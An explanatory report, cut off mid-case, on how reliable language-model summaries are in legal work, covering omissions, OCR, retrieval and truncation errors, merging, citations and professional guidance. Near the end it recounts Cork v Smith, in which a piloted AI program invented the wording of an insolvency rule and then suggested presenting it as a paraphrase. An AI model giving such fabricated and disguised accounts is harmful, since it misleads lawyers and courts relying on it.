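# Language-model summaries in legal and professional work: what reliability is required and how far it can be shown

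## What it means to rely on a summary

Lawyers, judges and government officials increasingly act on summaries written by large language models. A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. When a user supplies a document and asks for a summary, the program writes one a word or part of a word at a time. At each step it picks a likely continuation of the instruction, the document and the summary so far. The result usually reads well, but it may contain things that are not in the document or omit things the reader needed, because the basic procedure does not compare the finished summary with the document. Vendors can add such a comparison.

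A summary condenses a document or set of documents, called its source. Long before language models, busy people relied on summaries written by clerks, paralegals and junior lawyers. Relying on a summary means acting on it, for example by settling a claim, signing a purchase agreement or refusing an application. How reliable the summary has to be depends on what its reader is about to do.

### Where lawyers and officials use summaries

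A deposition is testimony that a witness gives under oath before trial, and the transcript often runs to hundreds of pages. Litigators want summaries of these transcripts early, while they are still assessing the case. Farzi, Dietz and Lewis (2026), in *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions*, worked with nine public transcripts from civil cases that averaged about 3,760 lines each. In a company purchase, the buyer takes on the target's leases, loans and supply agreements, and the buyer's lawyers have to find, for example, the one contract that a key supplier can end if the target is sold.

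Court judgments are also long, and in some countries many readers would prefer them in another language. *Advantages of Domain Knowledge Injection for Legal Document Summarization* (2026) covers summaries of Indian judgments in English and Hindi. The difficulty with regulations and official guidance is their length. The director of a US tax firm told Thomson Reuters, for its *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* (2026), that accounting guidance runs to hundreds of pages and that AI would be a great help in getting through it.

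Governments also use language models to summarize responses to public consultations. Consult, a tool from the UK government's Incubator for AI, generates themes from the answers to each question and sorts the responses under them. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) assesses the tool on a Scottish Government consultation about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures, and the Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool evaluation* covers a similar system. The UK Home Office has a tool for more sensitive material, which summarizes asylum interviews for the officials who decide the claims.

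Survey estimates of how common AI summaries are in professional work vary considerably with who was asked. Thomson Reuters, which sells AI tools to lawyers, surveyed 1,514 legal, tax, risk and government professionals in 27 countries in October and November 2025. Forty percent said their organizations were using generative AI, up from 22% a year earlier. Among legal professionals who used it, 73% used it to summarize documents. The company drew its sample from its own lists and screened out people unfamiliar with AI, so the shares across the professions as a whole are probably lower.

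American federal judges look more cautious. In *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) surveyed a random sample of 502 judges, and 112 responded. More than 60% of respondents had used some AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. According to LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026), 7.3% (about eight judges) used AI to summarize text or audio. Their law clerks may do more of it; Jaitley and colleagues think judges are more likely to under-report AI use in their chambers than to over-report it. In the executive branch, federal agencies reported summarization as a common use of AI in both high-impact and low-impact programs (GovExec, 2026).

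None of these figures separates people who read the source as well from people who read only the summary.

### Faithfulness, completeness and material error

An unsupported statement is one in a summary that the source contradicts or does not back up. Many people call it a hallucination. Faithfulness is the degree to which the source supports the summary. A prompt in *Towards Long Context Hallucination Detection* (2025) uses a strict standard, under which a whole summary is unfaithful if even one statement contradicts the document or adds information the document neither contains nor implies.

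Unsupported statements in a summary can be small and plausible. Farzi and colleagues give an example of a deposition summary that includes a "life insurance policy" valued at $10 million. The transcript supports the amount but not the words "life insurance".

An omission is information in the source that a summary leaves out even though its purpose requires it. Completeness is the degree to which a summary contains what its reader needs from the source. Purpose matters because every summary leaves out most of its source. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Law* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2023; current version covers research up to July 2026) notes that the reader of a case summary may need facts, holdings and procedural history, while a contract summary may have to include obligations and exceptions, and concludes that no single checklist suits all summaries. The same contract summary can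 therefore be complete for a finance director and badly incomplete for a litigator.

Faithfulness and completeness can come apart entirely. Take an invented scrap of testimony and a summary of it:

> Source: "I saw Mr. Hale's van outside the warehouse at nine. Now that I look at the photograph, I can't say it was his."
>
> Summary: The witness testified to seeing Mr. Hale's van outside the warehouse at nine.

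A summary of testimony may report that a witness identified someone but omit that the witness withdrew the identification a moment later. The transcript supports every word of the summary, yet a lawyer who reads only the summary will believe that the identification stands.

Omissions are also harder to spot. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) points out that missing information leaves no text to inspect. It tested eight existing kinds of automatic checker, some in locally adapted versions, on 80 pairs of summaries of meeting transcripts. In each pair, one summary contained a given fact and the other lacked it. The best checker would rank a randomly chosen incomplete summary as more suspect than a randomly chosen complete one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

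Omissions and unsupported statements are sometimes hard to tell apart. Suppose a lease lets the tenant leave in June provided that all the rent is paid, and the summary reads only "The tenant may leave in June." One marker will call this an omitted condition and another an unsupported statement, because the lease grants no unconditional right. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous* (2025) uses the term "decontextualization" for a summary sentence that changes the meaning of the source by dropping crucial context, and treats it as one of the things that make a sentence's accuracy hard to judge.

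The best evidence that lost context changes decisions comes from finance. In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a language model cut management's discussion of results in each of 300 quarterly company filings to about 4% of its length. Two other models then read either the original or the summary and judged whether the outlook was bearish, neutral or bullish. With an ordinary summarizing prompt, the judgment changed for 31.5% of the filings. Some of these changes are noise, since the same models' judgments changed for 7.0% of filings when they read the original again. The summaries tended to keep the headline results but lose the caveats and comparisons that put them in proportion, which made up 25% of the facts in the originals and 9% in the summaries. When the researchers restored the missing context, the original judgment returned in 37% of the changed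 cases, against 16 to 19% when they added the same number of random or boilerplate facts instead. This suggests that missing context explains a good part of the effect, but not all of it.

Models made the decisions in that experiment, and investment outlooks are not legal judgments, so the 31.5% does not carry over to a law office. The mechanism very plausibly does, because legal documents are full of provisos. A similar problem appears in science. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared summaries by models with summaries by people and found that the odds of a broad generalization were nearly five times as high in the models' versions. Newer models have since replaced those tested, which dated from early 2025.

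A material error is an unsupported statement or an omission that could change the decision taken or the legal position of someone affected. The invented words "life insurance" may be harmless if the parties dispute only the sum, but decisive if they dispute what kind of policy it was. Whether an error is material therefore depends on the decision as well as the error, so a marker has to know what the summary is for. A system's failure rate is the share of its summaries that contain an error serious enough to fail them under a stated marking rule. The rate has to be reported with that rule, because a strict marker and a lenient one will get different rates from the same summaries.

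### Three roles of a summary

A summary is an orientation aid when someone reads it alongside the source to find their way around the source. For example, a litigator reads a two-page summary of a deposition to learn which topics came up and where, then opens the transcript.

A summary is a substitute when someone reads it instead of the source. Some systems are explicitly designed for this use. *Gavel* (2026), a study of how well models summarize long case files, prompts models to write a summary that would let the reader grasp the case "without consulting the source files". More often, a summary probably becomes a substitute without anyone deciding that it should, such as when someone has forty transcripts and time to read only three.

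A lawyer may also present a summary to a court or a client as an accurate account of the source. The court or client then relies on a summary that someone else commissioned, and may not know that a model wrote it.

A summary's role depends on the reader, and the same paragraph can serve in all three roles within a week. Permission to summarize therefore doesn't determine which role the summary will have. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) is official guidance for judges in England and Wales. Wiggin's *AI and the Judiciary*, a law firm's note on an update to the guidance, reports that the guidance accepts AI as potentially helpful for summarizing large bodies of text and warns against using it for legal research or analysis. A judge could read such a summary either before the bundle or in place of it, and the summary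 would have a different role in each case.

The same failure rate has very different consequences in these roles. Suppose 2% of a system's summaries contain a material error, or about ten in a batch of 500. If every reader also reads the source, and doing so corrects nine errors in ten, about one error reaches a decision. If the readers stop at the summary, all ten do. The chance that a summary introduces a material error into a decision is *f*(1 − *c*), where *f* is the failure rate and *c* is the chance that the reader corrects the error in time by reading the source. An organization that can accept one affected decision in 500 can therefore tolerate a failure rate of 2% when *c* is 0.9, but only 0.2% when *c* is zero.

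The nine in ten is only an illustration, and it may be too high for omissions. A reader who uses the summary to choose which pages to open will probably catch a false statement about those pages, but has no reason to turn to a passage that the summary left out. For omissions, then, *c* can fall close to zero even though the reader did open the source, because the orientation aid has become a substitute for every page the reader did not open.

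A lawyer who presents a summary to a court as true can count only on corrections made before filing. The judge or the other side may well notice an error later, but by then the lawyer has already made the false statement. Legal representatives are responsible for the accuracy of whatever they put before a court, according to a passage of the guidance for judges quoted in Doughty Street Chambers' *Updated Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders*. Clients are less able than judges to catch a mistake, since many of them hired a lawyer because they could not read the source themselves.

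### Verification, assurance and the assurance gap

Verification means checking a particular summary against its source. One American chief legal officer told Thomson Reuters that people should check AI work as a senior lawyer would check a junior associate's. Software can do part of this checking. Farzi and colleagues built a prototype in which one model extracts individual facts from a deposition, with page and line numbers, and a model then grades the summary against that list for completeness, citation support and accuracy. A language model that grades another model's output is called an LLM judge. It can also make errors, and Farzi and colleagues leave every edit to the lawyer.

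Verifying one summary does not show whether the next is reliable. A department that summarizes thousands of interviews to save time cannot check every summary as thoroughly as if its staff had read the full transcript, because it would then save no time. It needs grounds for trusting summaries that nobody has checked. In this report, assurance means evidence and argument that a summarizing system is as reliable as its use requires. *Mind the Gap*, an undated paper from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, defines assurance more broadly to include any method for measuring the quality, reliability and trustworthiness of an AI product or the organization behind it. The paper describes assurance for systems based on large language models as still in its infancy. Sun and colleagues found related confusion in legal research, where studies often measure only one property,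 such as task accuracy or citation support, so that "reliability" refers to different evidence from one study to the next.

The target for assurance is the reliability requirement, which is the highest acceptable proportion of summaries with a material error, given what someone will decide on them. It depends on the decision and the people it affects, so a better model does not change it. Whoever is responsible for the decision must set the requirement and settle beforehand how readers will use the summaries, because that determines *c*.

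The assurance gap is the distance between the reliability a decision requires and the reliability the evidence shows. Suppose an office needs a failure rate of no more than 0.2%, but its tests so far can rule out only rates above 5%. The evidence falls short by a factor of 25. The gap would be just as wide if the system's true failure rate were 0.1%, because nobody has shown that it is. Better evidence narrows the gap. Having staff read the sources again also narrows it, because the summaries can then be less reliable, but this takes up much of the time the summaries were supposed to save.

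## How a model summarizes a legal document and where errors enter

The reliability of a summary depends on the whole system that produced it, not only on the language model. Before the model writes, software may have to turn scanned pages into text, split a long document into parts and choose which parts to use. Afterwards, it may merge partial summaries and attach references to the source. A lawyer who pastes a short typed contract into a chatbot skips most of these steps, while a firm that reviews thousands of scanned leases may need all of them. Each step works mainly with what earlier steps passed on, so if an early step drops a condition from the document, later steps seldom restore it.

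### One lease and six wrong summaries

Suppose that a company rents a shop for ten years. Clause 1 of the lease defines the Start Date as 1 March 2025. Many pages later, clause 14 gives the tenant one chance to leave early:

> The Tenant may end this Lease on the third anniversary of the Start Date by giving the Landlord at least six months' written notice, provided that on that anniversary the Tenant has paid all rent due and gives vacant possession of the Property.

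Giving vacant possession means handing the premises back empty of people and belongings. A correct summary would read: "The tenant may end the lease on 1 March 2028 by giving at least six months' written notice, provided that it has paid all rent due and gives vacant possession." To be safe, the tenant should give notice by the end of August 2027.

The table shows six ways a summary can get the clause wrong. We assume that the tenant relies on the summary alone and that a court would enforce the clause as written.

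| Error | Wrong summary | Does the tenant lose the right to leave? |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped condition | "The tenant may end the lease on 1 March 2028 by giving six months' written notice, provided that it has paid all rent due." | Yes, if it leaves its shelving or a subtenant behind |
| "May" turned into "must" | "The tenant must end the lease on 1 March 2028, giving six months' written notice, paying all rent due and giving vacant possession." | No, but it may give up a shop it was entitled to keep |
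| Wrong date | "The tenant may end the lease on 1 March 2029 …" | Yes, if it waits until 2028 to give notice |
| Wrong party | "The landlord may end the lease on 1 March 2028 …" | Yes, because it does not know that it has the right and lets the deadline pass |
| Rule too general | "The tenant may end the lease at any time by giving six months' written notice …" | Yes, if it chooses any other date |
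| Invented term | "… and pays a fee of three months' rent." | No, but it may pay money it does not owe, or stay to avoid paying |

Four of the six errors can therefore make the tenant lose its right to leave, though the outcome depends on the details. If the summary gave the date as 1 March 2027, the tenant would probably serve an invalid notice in 2026, but could still serve a valid one in time if the landlord objected promptly. An invented term can also make the tenant lose the right if it concerns the conditions for leaving. A tenant who read about an invented 28-day grace period for unpaid rent might leave still owing money, and the lease would continue.

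Other readers would rank the errors differently. A bank lending against the building would care a great deal about "must", because that error makes the lease appear to provide seven fewer years of rent.

### Scanning and text extraction

Many leases exist only as scans, so software has to turn the image of each page into text. Traditional optical character recognition (OCR) identifies the characters one by one. Firms increasingly use vision-language models instead, which take in an image and generate text as a language model does. These models handle complicated layouts well, but they tend to produce a word that is likely in context, even when the page has a different one.

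Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) measured this tendency in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*. They took 1,455 single-page documents in English, Chinese and Korean, altered about 5% of the characters, and had 15 systems transcribe the pages. The altered words were legible, so a faithful system would have copied them. When the researchers scrambled the inner letters of English words, traditional OCR and Gemini 3 Flash, a general-purpose model from Google, never restored the original word. Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, silently restored 27% of the scrambled words, and olmOCR-2-7B, a model built for document transcription, restored 59%. The alterations also caused some general-purpose models to make more mistakes in the surrounding unaltered words, up to 7.3 times as many as on clean pages.

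An extraction tool that corrects typing errors may be useful to a lawyer, but it could also change an unusual company name into a common one. The experiment used altered words in ordinary web text, so it doesn't measure how often this happens to dates and sums in scanned leases, but it does show that the choice of tool matters a great deal. Standard tests may not reveal the difference between tools. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), which examines transcriptions of historical Uruguayan documents, reports that clean modern pages dominate many benchmarks, so a good score may partly reflect skill at guessing from context.

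Extraction can also change the meaning of a document even when every character is correct. *When Good OCR Is Not Enough* (Sun, wangdexian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a contract in which someone had struck out a 90-day delivery deadline and replaced it with 60 days. The extracted text lost the strikethrough and read "ninety (90) sixty (60) days". The language model given this text could not identify the deadline and attributed the wording to a drafting error. In the lease, a struck-out "three" before "six months' written notice" could lose its strikethrough in the same way, and the summary might then give either period.

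The researchers gathered 570 hard-to-process documents and tested how well a model could answer questions from the extracted text. Where strikethrough, color or similar formatting carried meaning, the ten extraction systems averaged 82.9% text accuracy, but the model answered only about 53% of questions correctly. On watermarked pages, text accuracy was 80.5% but answer accuracy was 90.2%, presumably because a model can fill in a damaged word from its context. Tables that ran across two pages, as a rent schedule might, scored poorly on both measures, with 40.7% for text and 63.8% for answers. A firm therefore can't infer from high text accuracy that its summaries start from reliable text.

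### Splitting the document and retrieving passages

Many systems next divide the text into parts, usually called chunks, either because the document is too long for the model to process at once or so that they can search it and use only the relevant passages. Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets*, explain why this causes problems for legal text. Clauses depend on definitions and cross-references elsewhere, and an exception may rest on something many pages earlier. A chunk on its own can therefore look complete but no longer mean what it meant in the document.

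The break clause in the lease, clause 14, depends on clause 1 in this way. A model that receives clause 14 without clause 1 cannot work out the date. It may sensibly write "the third anniversary of the Start Date", but it may also count from another date in the passage, such as the date of signature. If the document is split after "written notice", the first part appears to give an unconditional right to leave, and the second has the conditions but not the right they apply to. Splitting at paragraph breaks makes this less likely, but it helps less if the lease sets out each condition as a separate sub-clause.

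Retrieval means choosing the parts of a document that seem relevant to a question or topic. In a common method, software converts each part into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, does the same for the question, and picks the parts whose numbers are closest to the question's. This works badly when many documents say nearly the same thing. Reuter and colleagues tried it on 362 non-disclosure agreements, which are largely standard text apart from names, dates and a few other details. More than 95% of the retrieved passages came from the wrong agreement. In one case, a question about an agreement with Evelozcity retrieved the heading of an agreement with ROI Corporation.

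A landlord with hundreds of leases on one template would face the same problem. The summary of one shop's lease could give the break date from the lease of the shop next door, and the sentence would look plausible. Reuter and colleagues added a summary of about 150 characters, naming the agreement and its subject, to every part of each document. This roughly halved the rate of mismatch across the four collections they tested, but the remaining rate was still considerable. Summaries designed with legal experts generally did no better than generic ones, even though they distinguished the agreements more precisely. A system asked to summarize one known lease can avoid drawing on the wrong lease by searching only that one, though it can still miss a relevant clause.

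### What fits into the context window

The context window is the most text a model can handle at once, including the instructions, the source and the answer. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Early systems had small context windows. Deroy, Ghosh and Ghosh (2024), in *Applicability of Large Language Models and Generative Models for Legal Case Judgement*, used several models limited to 4,096 tokens. Because the UK Supreme Court judgments in their test set averaged about 14,500 words, the researchers had to summarize them in pieces. Windows of 128,000 tokens or more have since become common, and an ordinary lease fits easily within them.

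A larger context window helps only if the software uses it. A clear example comes from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). In February 2025 an executive order gave federal agencies 30 days to review their contracts. In March Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, wrote a program to sort the VA's contracts. He finished a first version on his second day. The news organization ProPublica obtained the code and the instructions to the model and published its findings that June.

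The program gave the model only the first 10,000 characters, or about 2,500 words, of each contract. In a first pass, the model extracted details such as the contract number and total value. In a second, it used the same text to judge whether the contract was "munchable", the program's term for one the VA could cancel. Experts consulted by ProPublica pointed out that OpenAI had models that accepted more than 50 times as much text. Lavingia said he had to use an older model that the department already had a contract for.

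The results contained some serious mistakes. The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. For one contract it returned "not found" in every field but still labeled it munchable because it had no evidence of direct clinical support. That contract covered maintenance of ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients, and its text described the lifts as critical safety devices.

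Truncation explains only part of this. The instructions did not properly define terms such as "core medical", and the model was told to spare work that directly supported patient care, so it flagged internet service for VA offices as cancelable. Some of the wrong values came from outdated versions of contracts or from irrelevant numbers on the page. Better instructions could not have fixed the errors caused by truncation, because the model would still not have received the later pages.

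The effect on contracts is harder to establish. The program flagged more than 2,000, and ProPublica identified at least two dozen of them that the department had since canceled, but this does not show that the program's output caused the cancellations. Lavingia said people reviewed every contract before termination and VA staff corrected the wrong values, and the department described several rounds of review by its employees. According to ProPublica, Democratic members of the Senate Committee on Veterans' Affairs later counted 655 canceled contracts in all and complained that the department's own lists were incomplete.

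With a limit of 2,500 words, the software might process the lease's parties, definitions and rent but stop before clause 14. The summary would then omit the break right. A reader could not tell this summary from one of a lease with no break right, unless the software warned that it had cut the text.

### Uneven use of a long input

A model may process a whole document but use some parts more than others. Researchers often describe a U-shaped pattern, in which material at the beginning and end of a long input is more likely to appear in the output than material in the middle.

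Elaraby and Litman (2025), in *ARC*, looked for this pattern in eight open models' summaries of 1,049 Canadian legal opinions. Annotators had marked the sentences that contained the issues, reasons and conclusions. These sentences made up less than 8% of the opinions but two thirds of the summaries that experts had written. Unlike the experts, the models drew mostly on the beginnings and ends of the opinions. The models covered less of the important sentences' content when those sentences came later on average, but the correlation was weak (between −0.14 and −0.21 across the full collection). All eight models were fairly small, with at most 14 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training).

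*Unstructured Evidence Attribution for Long Context Query Focused Summarization* (2025) reports that every base model tested also neglected the middle of documents when picking out passages as evidence for its summaries. In one collection, made up of legal documents, the material in the reference summaries came disproportionately from the end.

Other measurements suggest a smaller effect. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), the average similarity between a summary and its source ranged from 0.828 to 0.860 for the beginning of the source and from 0.822 to 0.842 for the middle, across models and datasets. Those sources were product reviews and news interviews, which are much shorter than most leases. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that some models favor the beginning and others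 the end, and that the bias varies with input length and task. The bias can be marginal in practical retrieval systems.

The evidence therefore doesn't support a general rule that models overlook the middle of a contract, but it is a reason to test the particular model with important clauses in different places, such as a break right in clause 14 of 30. Document order is also worth testing when a system summarizes a lease together with later amendments and side letters. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which summaries of tweets could favor whichever dialect group came first.

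### Summarizing the parts and merging the results

When a document is too long for a single pass, a system can summarize each part, join neighboring summaries, summarize those, and repeat until one summary remains. This is called hierarchical merging. After the first round, the model works only from its own earlier summaries, not from the source. If the summary of one part leaves out vacant possession, later rounds cannot restore it. Merging can also introduce mistakes. One partial summary might read "It may end the lease on the third anniversary", where "it" means the tenant. The same sentence appears to give the right to the landlord if it is placed after a paragraph about the landlord's repairs.

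More rounds of merging give the model more chances to drop a condition. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmentation as Synthesis* (2026) compares two ways to merge *N* retrieved passages into *M*. If the system merges one pair at a time, the model may rewrite an early passage up to *N* − *M* times. If the system merges all the pairs in each round at once, the limit is about log₂(*N*/*M*), rounded up. With 16 passages and one final text, the model may rewrite a passage up to 15 times the first way and up to four times the second. If each rewrite had a 95% chance of keeping the vacant possession condition, a figure chosen only for illustration, the condition would survive four rewrites about 81% of the time but 15 rewrites only about 46% of the time.

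*Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (Ou and Lapata, 2025) tested whether summaries improve when the model receives source passages again at each merge. Ou and Lapata split 151 sets of US federal court documents, averaging about 156,000 tokens, into parts of 8,000 tokens and compared the resulting summaries with summaries by experts. Their main measure combines the share of facts in the model's summary that the expert's summary supports with the share of the expert's facts that the model's summary contains. With the larger of two Llama 3.1 models, ordinary merging scored 48.2 out of 100, and adding relevant source passages raised this to 49.8. A single pass over the text, truncated to fit the model's window, scored 41.5.

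Merging was clearly better than truncation in this test, and returning to the source improved the score slightly more. When the researchers replaced the earlier summaries with source passages, the score fell to between 40.6 and 43.8. The passages were accurate but left room for less of the document.

The automatic score may understate how much using source passages improves faithfulness. Ou and Lapata also checked the claims in summaries of a novel by hand. They found 59% correct with ordinary merging and 73% correct with the best version that used source passages. This result is suggestive at most, because they checked only one book.

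### Instructions on length and focus

The prompt usually sets a length, and a short limit forces the model to leave things out. Elaraby and Litman asked for summaries as long as the experts' own, then checked whether they included the facts in the important sentences. Depending on the model, the summaries omitted 28% to 47% of these facts and misstated only 3% to 6%. A language model graded the summaries, and newer and larger models may do much better. Still, all eight models omitted far more facts than they misstated. They also covered the courts' conclusions better than the issues and the reasons.

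Shortening can also make a rule too general. If a model drops the words "on the third anniversary of the Start Date", the tenant appears free to leave at any time. The law firm Freshfields similarly warns in *The AI Blind Spot* (2026) that in investigation reports, models may overstate a factual finding when the evidence supports only a qualified conclusion. The firm gives no measured rate, but its warning fits the loss of caveats in the experiment with company filings and the broad generalizations in summaries of scientific papers.

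Instructions about focus cause other errors. Suppose the landlord's lawyer asks for a summary of "the tenant's obligations". The model may leave out the break clause because it gives the tenant a right. Or it may present the clause as an obligation, which can easily turn "may" into "must", as in "The tenant must give six months' notice, pay all rent due and give vacant possession." A template has a similar effect. If it has a box for "break fee" and the lease contains no such fee, a model may write "none", but it may also supply a figure typical of other leases.

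Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025), in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, studied the effect of assigning the model a role in the legal process through the prompt. OpenAI's o1 and Meta's Llama 3.3 each wrote four summaries of 200 Swiss Federal Supreme Court judgments, half criminal and half private law, for a total of 1,600 summaries. One prompt asked for a summary without assigning a role, and another told the model it was a judge. The other two told it to act as the prosecutor or defense attorney in criminal cases, and as the plaintiff's or respondent's attorney in private law cases.

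Other language models then listed the facts and legal reasoning in each judgment, marked whether each item helped or hurt one of the parties, and checked which items the summaries contained. Summaries written for attorneys generally included fewer of the facts than those for a judge or for no specified reader. The results for legal reasoning were less consistent.

The tilt toward one side was small on the automatic measure. In criminal cases, summaries for the defense attorney included facts that helped the defendant at a rate only 1 to 4 percentage points higher than facts that hurt. Summaries written with no assigned role leaned further toward the defendant, with a difference of about 5 points. The contrast between roles was clearer for reasoning. All the criminal summaries included more of the reasoning against the defendant, but the difference was about 3 points in the defense attorney's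 version and 10 in the prosecutor's.

The effect was much stronger when three annotators with Swiss legal training read summaries of ten of the judgments. In the criminal cases, they rated all of o1's defense attorney summaries as favorable to the defense, compared with fewer than 20% of its prosecutor summaries. However, only five of the ten cases were criminal, and the annotators agreed only moderately. They may also have reacted to the order and framing of the arguments, which a count of included facts does not capture.

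The prompts probably account for part of this. For the attorney roles, Cho and colleagues told the model to present arguments supporting the client and to refute likely counterarguments. The prosecutor's prompt required attention to both incriminating and exculpatory facts, as Swiss law does. The experiment can't separate the effect of the role from the effect of these instructions. A partisan summary is not an error when a lawyer asks for one, but it can mislead a colleague who finds it in the file without its prompt and takes it for a neutral account. Cho and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, that a model could infer the user's role from earlier conversations and adapt its summaries without being asked.

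### References to the source

Many legal tools attach a page or clause number to each sentence of the summary. The model can write the references as it goes, or separate software can look for matching passages afterwards. References make checking much faster. If the summary leaves out the condition of vacant possession but refers to clause 14, a tenant who opens the clause will see it.

A reference can, however, be real and relevant and still fail to support the sentence. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, give an example from American procedure. Someone who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether the time limit for an appeal is 30 days. A model could answer yes and cite Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure, which exists and sets a 30-day limit for ordinary civil cases. But the next provision allows 60 days when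 a federal agency is a party. Software that checks only whether the citation exists and concerns the right topic would pass the wrong answer. Similarly, "The tenant may end the lease at any time (clause 14)" cites the right clause, but the clause does not support the sentence.

Merging also complicates citation. Ou and Lapata found that models had trouble producing accurate citations, and that citations were the least effective of their three methods for choosing supporting passages. One system they compared removed the citations from each partial summary and renumbered the summaries before the next merge. A citation in the final text of such a system points to another summary, and a reader would have to trace it back through every round of merging to reach the lease.

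References also point only to the passages the summary draws on. If the model has drawn mainly on the beginning and end of a document, most of the references will point there. A tenant could follow every reference and find each sentence correct without ever reading clause 14.

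## What lawyers must check before they rely on a summary

Regulators in the United States and England require lawyers to be competent and hold them responsible for their work whatever tools they use. A solicitor who relies on a model's summary to advise a tenant on a break clause therefore still has a professional duty to get the advice right. The regulators' guidance mentions summaries only occasionally and rarely specifies how much of the source a lawyer must read. The American Bar Association (ABA) has come closest to specifying this, with an example about contracts.

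### The American Bar Association's contract example

In July 2024 the American Bar Association's ethics committee published Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI. The committee treated checking AI output as part of a lawyer's duty of competence, and concluded that the right amount of checking depends on the tool and the task. The opinion is advisory, but state regulators and courts often consult such opinions, and most states base their rules of conduct for lawyers on the association's model rules.

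In the committee's example, a lawyer wants to use a model to summarize a large number of long contracts. The lawyer first tests the tool on a smaller subset by reading those contracts and comparing them with their summaries. If the summaries are accurate, the lawyer would not necessarily have to read all the contracts. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) describes this approach as a sliding scale.

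In the example, some contracts are read only in summary, so the committee accepted that a summary can sometimes substitute for its source. It also accepted that testing the tool can replace checking each summary.

The committee did not say how thorough the test must be. Suppose a buyer's lawyer has summaries of 500 supply contracts, reads 20 of the contracts and finds that one summary omits a notice period. The opinion gives no minimum size for the subset, although a handful of correct summaries can rule out only high failure rates. It sets no limit on errors, so the lawyer cannot tell whether one in 20 is acceptable. It also leaves open whether the lawyer should choose the 20 at random, and whether a summary counts as accurate if everything in it is true but it omits a termination right.

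It is also unclear how long a test remains valid, because the vendor may replace the model, the firm may rewrite the instructions it gives the model, or the documents may change. For example, a lawyer who tested the tool on typed contracts has learned little about how it handles scanned ones.

Holland & Knight find the example less helpful for legal research and drafting, probably because sampling suits a batch of similar contracts, whereas a research memo is usually a single document in which each citation can be wrong for a different reason.

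### What later guidance adds

Later guidance has clarified who is responsible for checking more than how much checking is enough. Conley (2025), in *Duty of Competence & Generative AI*, reviewed advice from the ABA and state bars and identified verification as a common theme. Conley also asks lawyers to resist "automation complacency", a decline in people's ability to understand or do the tasks they hand over to AI. Such a decline could weaken the ABA's approach over time, because a lawyer who seldom reads contracts in full may become worse at judging the few used to test the tool.

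The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which its House of Delegates approved on October 31, has one guideline on verifying AI-assisted work and another on recording, transcribing and summarizing conversations. It makes sense to treat conversations separately because software may have produced the transcript as well as the summary, so a lawyer who compares the two can miss an error they share.

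In August 2026, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) published *Misuse of AI*, a warning notice to solicitors and their firms in England and Wales. The SRA issued it mainly because of invented citations and breaches of confidentiality, but its definition of generative AI also covers document summaries. Solicitors remain accountable for their work however they prepare it, and supervisors remain accountable for the work of the people they supervise. The SRA does not prescribe how firms should meet its standards, but it asks for "a proportionate, risk-based approach".

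The notice also lists a rule that solicitors must be able to justify their decisions and actions. A solicitor who relies on a test of 20 contracts should therefore record which contracts it used, what errors turned up and why the result seemed good enough.

The SRA received 42 reports of AI-related wrongdoing between July 2025 and July 2026, according to the Law Gazette. The issues under investigation include inaccurate citations, supervision and confidentiality. The figure doesn't show how often AI-assisted work is wrong, because nobody knows how much of it there was or how many errors went unnoticed.

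### *Cork v Smith*

*R (Ayinde) v London Borough of Haringey* (2025) dealt with two cases involving false citations. The High Court held that lawyers who use AI for legal research must check the results against authoritative sources. The duty also applies to lawyers who rely on research that someone else did with AI.

*Cork v Smith* followed in May 2026 and began with a routine application. An insolvency practitioner was moving to a new firm, and the solicitors Pinsent Masons asked the court to transfer his cases to a replacement. Their draft order would also have released him from liability as a liquidator. The judge describes asking Pinsent Masons on March 20 what power the court had to order the release (Mullen, 2026, *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith*).

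A junior solicitor, called Lawyer A in the judgment, put the question to an AI program that the firm was piloting. The program's first answer relied on rule 12.39 of the insolvency rules, which is about inspecting court files. Lawyer A then asked about rule 12.37 instead, and the program answered that paragraph (5) expressly allowed the release. When Lawyer A asked for the exact words, the program generated wording for paragraph (5), with a warning to check it on the government's legislation website. The real paragraph (5) deals with who may apply when one of the outgoing office-holders is an administrator.

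Lawyer A sent the invented text to Samantha Poulton, a senior associate, without mentioning AI. Poulton had once looked for such a power without finding it, and thought Lawyer A had succeeded. On March 30 the partner, Steven Cottee, accepted the text without question and replied that the draft letter to the court looked "good to go". Poulton then reviewed the letter only cursorily because Cottee had already checked it.

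After both had approved the letter, Lawyer A asked the program for the wording again. It produced the same text with another warning, then failed to retrieve the rule. Its final advice was to check and quote the real wording or, failing that, to remove the quotation marks and present the text as a paraphrase. Lawyer A removed the quotation marks but kept the italics and the words "provides as follows", and sent the letter nine minutes later.

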